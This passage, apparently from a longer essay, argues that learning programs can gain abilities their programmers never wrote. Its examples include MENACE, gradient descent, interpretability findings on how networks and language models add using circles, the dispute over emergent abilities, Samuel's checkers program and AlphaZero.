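The secretary can do this only because somebody compiled the directory, just as the factory runs only because there is energy in the coal. Ashby accepted this kind of limit. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, he writes that both people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. But the third line of the argument fails because both theorems limit the output by everything that goes in, including data and feedback that the programmers did not create. The man with the broken pipe did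 not supply the directory. Similarly, the people who write a language model's training code did not write the millions of documents it learns from, and most of them have read at most a tiny fraction of those documents.

In *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff applies the same distinction to chess. If a programmer lists all the "good" moves, the computer can be no better than its designer. If the computer considers more alternatives than the programmer could and records what succeeded, it can become better than the programmer, who does not need to know all the moves it chooses from.

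Selection by results can still fail in practice, and Ashby spent much of his 1956 essay on how long it takes. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible settings. Testing every combination would take 100^1,000 tests. If the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take little more than a day at one per second. Most real problems presumably fall somewhere in between.

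*the legend of john henry's cerebellum* notes in a discussion of Ashby that people must also be able to recognise a solution. Chess has a clear test, because the rules define a win. Ashby hoped to use his amplifier on society, and imagined asking it for fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A country could meet all three conditions and still be a horrible place to live. The machine might be far better than its designers at finding arrangements that pass their test, but this would not correct a mistake in the test.

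### Conservation of information

Robert Marks and William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design, have developed a reply to arguments like Ashby's. In papers published from 2009 on, they argue that whatever makes a search succeed must itself have a source. They apply this mainly to evolution, but it also concerns programs that search for solutions.

Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the problem has a difficulty of 10 bits. A hint that narrows the search to 16 boxes raises the probability to 1/16 and lowers the difficulty to 4 bits. Dembski and Marks call this 6-bit reduction "active information".

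Dembski and Marks then ask how hard it would be to find such a good search by chance. If we treat all the boxes alike, the average probability of success across all possible searches is 1/1,024. At most one search in 64 can succeed with a probability of 1/16 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. Picking a search that good at random is therefore at least a 6-bit problem. They call this conservation of information, because finding the better search takes at least as much information as that search saves.

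The arithmetic is right, but it treats all possibilities as equally likely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, replying to an early version of the argument in 2007, objected that this is an assumption about the world. The no free lunch theorem needs the same assumption to imply that no learner beats random guessing. In a related criticism in 2015, the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English argued that ordinary physical laws tend to make similar organisms similarly successful, and that this helps evolution do much better than a blind search without anyone having designed it to.

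The argument also does not show that the active information comes from the programmer. Suppose the program gets no hint but may ask whether the prize is in a particular half of the remaining boxes. It will find the prize after ten answers, because each answer halves the number of boxes. Ashby's essay gives the same logarithm as the minimum number of yes-or-no answers any such search needs. The programmer has to know that halving is a good method, and deserves credit for that, but does not have to know where the prize is, because the ten bits come from the answers.

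Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* goes further and claims that computers can never become smarter. It compares two computers solving x + 2 = 5. A supercomputer tries only negative numbers and never succeeds. A pocket calculator starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time, and finds the answer on its fourth attempt. Speed helps only if the program's starting point suits its goal, and Mind Matters credits this match entirely to the programmer's skill and knowledge.

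The example shows that speed is not intelligence. But the calculator's programmer only had to know that the answer was not negative and how to test a guess, not that the answer was 3. With a harder equation, the same method could find an answer the programmer had no other way of finding.

Mind Matters also appeals to the halting problem, the fact that no procedure can always determine whether a program will run forever. It infers that computers can never be as smart as people because they can solve only narrow cases of problems such as understanding language, recognising images and playing any given game better than a human.

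Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950. He accepted that every machine has such limits but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of them. A person can see that some programs will stop, and so can another program, but nobody has a method that works for all programs. The halting problem is also irrelevant to perfect chess, because the exhaustive search is certain to stop, although it would take far too long.

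### What computation adds

Ashby's chess player learns from its environment. The program AlphaZero is a harder case because it taught itself chess with only the rules and games against itself. Its developers arguably supplied all its inputs, and a fairly short description of the rules and the learning procedure would be enough to reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues point out that the finished network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human. They think it would be absurd to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

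What it gained can be described as logical depth, a concept the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. Finzi and colleagues summarise the depth of a string as the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. A row of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million random digits are shallow too, because the shortest program has to contain them and only prints them out. Unless somebody finds a short cut, a list of perfect chess moves would be extremely deep, because the only known short program for it would take so long to run.

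Bennett also proved that no fast, simple process is likely to turn something shallow into something deep. This reverses the lesson people draw from the other two theorems, because a long computation can add depth to a string even though it cannot add much to the string's description length. The second reply to the argument is therefore that computation makes usable what was only implicit in the rules.

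Depth assumes that we can find a nearly shortest program, however long it runs. Finzi and colleagues instead ask what an observer with limited computing power can learn. They call their measure epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It depends on the program P*, which is the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

- X is the data.
- P is a program that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data. It must run within a time limit, T.
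- |P| is the length of the program in bits.
- log₂ 1/P(X) is the number of bits needed to record the actual data with the program's help. The better the program predicts the data, the fewer bits this takes.
- E means the average over the possible data.

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that P* leaves unpredicted. Suppose that some data take up 1,000 bits, and that only two programs run fast enough. One is 20 bits long and treats the data as noise, which leaves all 1,000 bits to record, for a total of 1,020. The other is 150 bits long but captures enough patterns to leave only 600 bits, for a total of 750. The second program has the smaller total, so it is P*, and the data have an epiplexity of 150 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600. Roughly speaking, this observer can learn 150 bits of structure from the data, and 600 bits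 look random to it.

Both quantities can grow when a deterministic program runs. Cryptographers use programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string of digits. The string has a low K because the key and the program are short, but cryptographers believe that someone without the key cannot feasibly tell it from noise. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if this is true, the string has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity.

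To show that computation can also create structure, they used simple programs called cellular automata. Each starts with a row of 64 cells that are on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict, given the starting row, what the row would be 48 steps later.

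- With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little more to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them.
- With rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high.

Description length can't explain the difference, since the three rules are equally short. In another test with rule 54, the researchers compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the steps. The direct model learned more and more structure as its computing power increased. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because that model had learned the short rule and could apply it repeatedly. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited time would need only the rulebook, but everyone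 else has to learn about openings, weak pawns and exposed kings.

Finzi and colleagues also question the belief that a model trained on human writing can't learn anything the writers did not use. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name a detective reveals at the end of a murder mystery, a reader must work out from the clues who did it, but the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues. In a small experiment, a program used a table of probabilities to generate 512-symbol sequences from a set of eight symbols, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the data never did.

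The researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, and they say the easier of their two methods is not rigorous. They think it likely, but have not proved, that the structure a limited observer has to learn can exceed the length of the generating program by any amount. High epiplexity also does not guarantee that what a model learns is useful for a particular task. The measure therefore can't show that a machine is smarter than its programmers, but it does show that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is false for one exact and sensible meaning of information.

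A defender could still object that the programmers, unlike the model, have the source code. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, describes a simulator used to train a risk model on financial crises. The model learns from the simulated prices because it has to discover their patterns. With the simulator's code, it might have almost nothing left to learn, but the code would help only if the model also had time to run it. AlphaZero's developers had all of its code, and they still had to let it play to find out which openings it would prefer.

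## How a program acquires abilities that nobody wrote

The abilities a program gains by playing are easiest to see in a machine with no electronics. By 1961 Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, had built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes and coloured beads. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine.

### Beads in matchboxes

MENACE always moves first. Michie (1963) explains in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* that it has 287 boxes, one for each position it can face if rotations and reflections count as the same. Each colour of bead stands for a square the machine could play in. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads roll towards a V-shaped partition, and the colour of the first to arrive decides the move. The box stays open until the game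 ends.

If MENACE wins, the operator adds three beads to each open box, in the colour that determined the move for that box. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour to each box. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that determined the move from each box.

The box for the empty board starts with four white beads for a corner, four lilac ones for the middle of a side and four gold ones for the centre. Its contents might change like this over four games:

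| Game | White (corner) | Lilac (side) | Gold (centre) | Chance of opening in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| Gold comes out, machine loses | 4 | 4 | 3 | 36% |
| White comes out, game is drawn | 5 | 4 | 3 | 42% |
| Lilac comes out, machine loses | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45% |
| White comes out, machine wins | 8 | 3 | 3 | 57% |

Michie chose how many beads each box started with, but every colour in a box had the same number, so no move had an advantage. The games produced all the later counts. He used the starting numbers to control how fast each box would change, reasoning that the most recent choices were most likely to be responsible for a result. Boxes for the machine's second, third and fourth moves started with three, two and one beads of each colour respectively, so a single loss could remove a late move but made little difference to the opening.

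In *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* (1991), the mathematical writer Martin Gardner describes MENACE's first tournament, in which Michie played 220 games against it over two days. Michie won easily at first. After seventeen games the machine opened only in corners, and after twenty it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to trap it, which worked until MENACE learned to deal with those too, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Noughts and crosses is a draw if both sides play correctly, so he could lose that often only because he was taking risks.

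Gardner designed an even smaller machine for readers who did not want to collect 300 matchboxes. It plays hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a nine-square board. Gardner's magazine column *How to build a game-learning machine* specifies 24 boxes with one bead for every legal move. The player removes the bead for the machine's last move when it loses and changes nothing when it wins. In a typical run, the machine played perfectly after 36 games, 11 of which it had lost.

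Gardner urged his readers not to analyse hexapawn before building the machine. Someone who followed his advice could build a perfect player without knowing how to play perfectly. Gardner wrote that learning machines do "what they have learned to do" instead of what people have told them to do. The rules for drawing and removing beads determine every step of the machine's play, but they don't specify which moves are good.

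Michie also had a computer simulate his matchboxes, at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they were playing at close to expert level after a few hundred games. When only the opening player learned and its opponent moved at random, the opening player never became infallible. Michie blamed the size of his rewards and punishments, which he thought had made the program settle on moves too early. What a machine learns can therefore depend on settings that contain no information about the game.

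### Gradient descent on one parameter

Michie pointed out that a device like MENACE works only if the possible positions are few enough to list one by one. There are too many possible sentences to make a matchbox for each. Modern systems instead calculate their output from a fixed number of parameters, whose values they adjust by a method called gradient descent.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x. The only training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. The programmer chose to measure mistakes by squared error, which is 16 here.

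The program then finds the slope, which is how fast the squared error changes as w increases. Calculus gives the formula 2 × x × (prediction − answer), so the slope is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The slope is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, 0.1, and subtracts the result from w. The new w is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and the program repeats the calculation.

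| w | Prediction | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

Each step removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3, the value that gives the right answer. The programmer wrote the formula w × x, the measure of error and the step size, but the 3 came from the example. If the correct answer had been 8, the same code would have approached 4. With a step size of 0.3, w would jump from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, moving further from 3 with each step. Michie thought something similar had gone wrong with his rewards.

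### From one parameter to a language model

A large language model starts with billions of parameters set at random, so its first predictions are useless. The training program gives it a passage such as "The capital of France is", and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1/8, its penalty is 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. With a probability of 1/4, the penalty would have been 2 bits.

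An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates a slope for every parameter, starting from the error in the output and working back through the layers. Each parameter moves a little in the direction that reduces the penalty, as w did. In practice, the program averages the slopes over many passages before it changes the parameters, then repeats the process with new passages.

Nobody specifies what the model should learn from a passage. Storing the answer to "36 + 59 =" would help the model predict it, but a general method of adding would also reduce the penalty on sums that were not in the training text. Training therefore tends to keep changes to the parameters that make such a method more effective, even if nobody has thought of the method. The model can learn grammar, rhyme and the rules of chess in the same way. People wrote most of the text, which affects who deserves credit for the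 result, but they did not write the parameters.

Reinforcement learning trains the model further, using its own attempts at a task. For example, developers can give the model a mathematics problem whose answer they know and have it attempt a solution sixteen times. A checking program scores the final answers. The training program then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed ones less probable, much as Michie added and removed beads. The developers don't have to supply the steps of the solution. The score can also come from people's ratings, as it did for the small model whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's.

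Michie had already realised that the program should compare each result with its recent average, so that a draw earns a reward when the program usually loses and a punishment when it usually wins. Modern methods often compare each attempt with the average of the others for the same reason. If all sixteen attempts fail, though, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. And if the checker accepts a bad solution, the model will learn to write bad solutions.

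This explains how training can produce an ability that nobody specified. To find out what the ability consists of, researchers have to examine the trained parameters, and they have done this most thoroughly for a very small network.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do modular addition, the arithmetic people use with clocks, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. Their "clock" had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 was 37. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but with a single layer.

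The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as a separate label, with nothing to indicate that 50 comes after 49. It soon got all the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, so it seemed only to have memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

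By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network was placing the numbers on circles and adding angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

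cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the clock, 10 has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, while 5 has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, the values for 90 degrees.

To choose its answer, the network scores all 113 candidates by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the sum. The right answer scores 1 because the angle is zero. If the numbers went round the circle once in order, the next number would score 0.998, almost as high. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number would score about −2.

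*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a smarter method than laying the numbers along a line, as a slide rule does. A line would need another rule for returning to the start after 112.

Patterns are easy to see in thousands of numbers, so the researchers tested their explanation in several ways. Of the 512 artificial neurons in the network's main calculating layer, 433 closely followed waves of a single frequency, and ten sines and cosines, two for each circle, described the output weights almost exactly. The researchers then removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, which greatly increased the errors. When they kept the five and removed almost everything else, the network's penalty fell by 70%. When they removed the ten sines and cosines from the signals to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

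With this understanding, they could trace what had happened during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually developed the trigonometric method, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method.

The researchers had chosen the network's layers, the update rule and the list of correct sums. They had also included weight decay, a rule that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, and the network never generalised without this or a similar rule. None of these included a circle or a sine. Mathematicians have known the identities for centuries, but nobody gave them to this network, and it took a lot of analysis to discover that the network was using them.

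Later work has clarified where the method comes from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in a simple two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which, roughly, patterns favoured by the random starting values come to dominate during training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits. So developers influence which method a network learns through the choices they make, even when they have no particular method in mind.

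### Arithmetic in full-size language models

GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B are language models with between six and eight billion parameters, and nobody trained them specifically to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested each one on all 10,000 problems that add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

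Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number as a position on several circles and a straight line, which together form a kind of helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 37, the circle of 2 records that the number is odd, the circle of 10 records that it ends in 7, and the line gives its rough size. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into a helix for the sum, using a method like the small network's.

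To test whether the models used the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, then overwrote its internal signal for that number with values calculated from their formula for the original one. These values had about 86% of the effect of copying in the model's own signal for the original number, compared with 37% for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix did not explain as well how the model multiplied by 1.5 or solved a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

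Other researchers describe the process differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and says there is still no unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival claim that the models rely on a collection of rules of thumb. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has neurons that respond to the last digit or the tens digit of a sum, which matches what Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These accounts may be compatible, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers can track a last digit.

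*Convergent Evolution* (2026) calls the circular patterns universal among language models. In models trained only to add, however, it finds that they depend on how the developers divide numbers into tokens. If a long number takes up several tokens, each piece of the answer is a sum that returns to 0 after 999, which makes it another clock problem. If the whole answer is one token, training may or may not produce circles.

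The models are still not reliable at arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of their mistakes in multiplication, reviews evidence that one part of a model estimates the size of an answer while another works out the exact remainder. A desk calculator is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, but nobody designed the language models' helix the way engineers designed every circuit in the calculator to do arithmetic.

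### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers often call such an ability "emergent", although they use the word in several senses. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere popularized it in 2022, defining emergent abilities as ones that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that some of these jumps in ability disappear if researchers measure performance differently.

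Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell review the dispute in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They take one example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of around 100 papers. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

The test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, which can make gradual improvement look like a leap. If answers have three digits and a model gets each one right independently, its score for whole answers is the cube of its score for digits. The last column of the table shows the score for digits, calculated from the reported scores on this assumption.

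| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

When answers are scored digit by digit, the smaller models were already making progress. The largest model also has more than 13 times as many parameters as the middle one, and a model of intermediate size might have had an intermediate score. The modular addition network gives another reason to suspect that seemingly sudden abilities develop gradually, since its method was developing out of sight for thousands of training passes before its sudden success.

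A person who needs a correct total has little use for an answer with only two digits right, so the strict score measures something real. Krakauer and colleagues add that other studies have questioned how many of the jumps can be explained by the choice of metric. This dispute matters more for forecasting than for whether machines can be smarter than their programmers, because no programmer wrote the ability to add, whether it appears suddenly or gradually.

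David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell object to how both sides use the word "emergence". David Krakauer and Mitchell work at the Santa Fe Institute, which specialises in complex systems, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. In complex systems research, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a new and simpler description. For example, engineers can predict how water will flow from its pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. By this definition, a surprising test score is not enough to show that a language model has an emergent ability. Researchers would need to find comparable organisation inside the model.

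By this standard the modular addition network is a good candidate, because ten sines and cosines describe most of what its parameters do. Krakauer and colleagues might still hesitate to call it emergent. They say that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, and suggest that training on text may have implicitly programmed language models. That may be a good reason to avoid the word "emergent", but it doesn't support the view that a program's abilities must come from its programmers, because programming in this sense comes from the text.

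Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They think intelligence consists in solving many problems quickly and with little effort by adapting a few ideas, which they call "less is more". Physicists, for example, used the idea that a force weakens with the square of the distance to understand both gravity and electric charge. A calculator has many capabilities but can't recognize that two of its methods are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models have at best shown emergent capability. They expect many of those capabilities to exceed people's, as the capabilities of calculators have for more than a century.

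A defender of the intelligence claim can therefore accept everything in this section about learned abilities. This position is more careful than McIver's, because it depends on what researchers find inside the models rather than on a list of tasks that machines fail. Some later findings count slightly against it. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and for questions about things that repeat in cycles, such as months. A group of just 28 neurons in one layer helps compute the sum. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small model apparently uses one addition circuit for plain numbers and letters that stand for numbers.

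Using one method for two kinds of problem is a modest example of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. It falls far short of noticing that gravity and electricity follow similar laws, and nobody has shown that most of a language model's abilities share their machinery in this way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also reports that the signals had to be amplified tenfold to steer the model's answers, and takes this as a sign that other parts of the model affect the result.

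### "Just more software"

Halpern's reply applies to every learned ability. He imagines a program trained to recognise cats and admits that nobody knows what it detects. The program may check only one pixel in the upper right corner, which happened to be "on" in all its pictures of cats. Halpern says AI's champions exploit our ignorance to suggest that the computer might be thinking. He predicts that investigators will eventually find out what such programs do, and that people will then see the supposed breakthrough as "just more software".

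This has already happened for the modular addition network. Anyone who has read the explanation can write the network's method down in a few lines of trigonometry, and it is no longer mysterious. Halpern is also right that not knowing how a program works is no reason to think it has a mind.

But the explanation doesn't support the programmer claim. Halpern calls a program preserved human thought, and the people who built the addition network did preserve their thinking about layers, penalties and step sizes in it. That thinking didn't include the method of adding on circles, which they learned about afterwards by studying the trained network. The finished network is software in the sense that a computer can run it, but nobody worked out its method and wrote it down.

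Halpern could use the explanation to argue for the intelligence claim instead:

1. Once investigators explain a trained program, it turns out to be just software.
2. Nothing that is just software is intelligent.
3. So no trained program is intelligent.

Interpretability research may well establish the first line. The second needs a separate defence, and the fact that we can explain something is a poor defence. A full explanation of how someone's brain adds 36 and 59 would contain only biology, but the person could still add.

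Halpern could answer that biology can produce thought and software can't. That may be true, but his argument would then rest on a difference between brains and computers, which he would have to establish whether or not anyone had explained how a particular program works.

An explanation of how a program works can still change our opinion of it. If we found that the cat program did depend on one pixel, we would learn that it had never been able to recognise cats, just as the covid detector that McIver describes had learned to recognise patients who were lying down rather than covid. Investigators who examined the addition network early in its training would have found something equally disappointing, a list of memorised answers. In the fully trained network, they found a method that worked on nearly all of the roughly 9,000 pairs of numbers it had never seen.

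## Machines that outperform the people who built them

Gousmett's conclusion covers every possible program, so one program more intelligent than its programmers would refute it. To judge a candidate fairly, we must first decide what counts as more intelligent and whom to compare it with. We could compare it with one programmer, the whole team, the best human specialist or the pooled knowledge of humanity, on one task or on most of the tasks people do.

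To disprove the programmer claim, a program only has to beat the whole team that wrote it. Comparing the program with the best specialist is stricter but useful, because a team can always recruit a specialist, as IBM did for Deep Blue. The people also have to compete unaided. A programmer who consults a chess engine plays as well as the engine, and if that counted as the programmer's own ability, no machine could ever outperform its programmers.

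### Samuel's checkers program

An early candidate is a checkers program that ran on the IBM 704, a 1950s computer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after eight or ten hours of play.

He gave it the rules and the minimax method, which it used to look ahead, usually at least three moves and sometimes as many as twenty. The scoring formula had one fixed part, the difference in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. He also listed 38 features of a position that might affect the chance of winning, but he did not specify how much each should count, or even whether it was good or bad. One of them, which he had found more or less by accident, measured how the pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board. It was not part of ordinary checkers advice.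 The formula used 16 features at a time, and the other 22 were held in reserve.

The program learned by comparing the formula's immediate score for a position with the score it reached after playing on and looking ahead. If the first score was +2 and the second was −3, the formula had rated the position too highly, so the program tended to reduce the weight of features that had raised the score and increase the weight of those that had lowered it. A feature that repeatedly proved unhelpful went to the back of the reserve list, and another took its place. The program practiced against a copy of itself whose formula did not change during a game. When the learning side won, the copy took over its formula, so the opponent improved too.

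In the first 28 of these games, the learning side won 16 and lost 12, and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". After Samuel corrected several faults, it won 18 games in a second series, lost 4 and drew 6. It played the middle game well but still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one.

Samuel also tried a version that stored positions and their scores. With 53,000 positions on tape, it played the opening very well but was only a better-than-average novice overall. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly. The version that adjusted its formula needed no stored positions.

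Samuel claims in his abstract that the program could outplay its author. The tests he describes in detail are mostly games between the two copies of the program, along with the opinions of fairly good amateurs, who found an early version "tricky but beatable". His claim is believable but modest, because a program could beat him without being close to the best player.

The program's reputation soon went much further. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account of the program's 1962 win over Robert Nealey, written by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team later worked out the result of perfect play. IBM presented Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players, but he did not win the state title until 1966. The game was heading for a draw until Nealey made an elementary mistake. The program then blundered too, but he missed his chance to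 save the game.

Nealey won a rematch the next year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Yet many people still believed that computers had mastered checkers. In 1992, when Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding body why it had rejected his proposal to study the game, a member asked whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years before.

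### AlphaZero

Samuel's program still depended on features that a person had listed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without such a list, by starting from the rules and playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The parameters start at random values. Before each move the program explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. This search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because they take account of what happens later. After a game with the result z, gradient descent adjusts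 the parameters, θ, to reduce this penalty:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is large when the estimate was far from the result. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64.
- −Σ π log p, summed over the possible moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search.
- c‖θ‖² keeps the parameters small, as weight decay did in the addition network.

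The improved network then guides the next searches, which find better moves for it to learn from. Samuel's program had used a similar idea, correcting a quick score by looking ahead.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. Silver and colleagues then had each fully trained version play 100 games against a leading program:

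| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The four-hour figure is a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at the same time. The conditions of the chess match may also have favoured AlphaZero. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for stored results. These details matter for judging which program was stronger, but they hardly affect the comparison with programmers, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player.

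AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so speed alone does not explain AlphaZero's play, though Marks and Gousmett might reply that it does. AlphaZero did much more calculation on each position and used what it had learned to choose which ones to examine.

AlphaZero's programmers chose the type of network, the search and the learning rule, and wrote in the rules of each game. They did not tell it how to play well, and in Go they could hardly have done so. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them. It credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. "General" here means that one method worked for three board games. The team trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play Go.

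### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what people knew about chess. During training it often played each of the twelve most popular human openings, although nobody had shown it any. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts, absent from the network at the start, appeared in it as it trained.

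Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that people did not have. They did this in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, of different strengths, disagreed about the best move.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it had rejected. They searched for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred continuation, and treated it as a candidate concept.
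3. They used examples of each concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves. They kept a concept only if this version then did better on examples it had not seen. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. Another 27.1% of the remaining concepts failed.

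Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
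| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

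The study had no comparison group of players who practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the grandmasters learning to look for strange moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which owns AlphaZero and has not released its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the work exactly.

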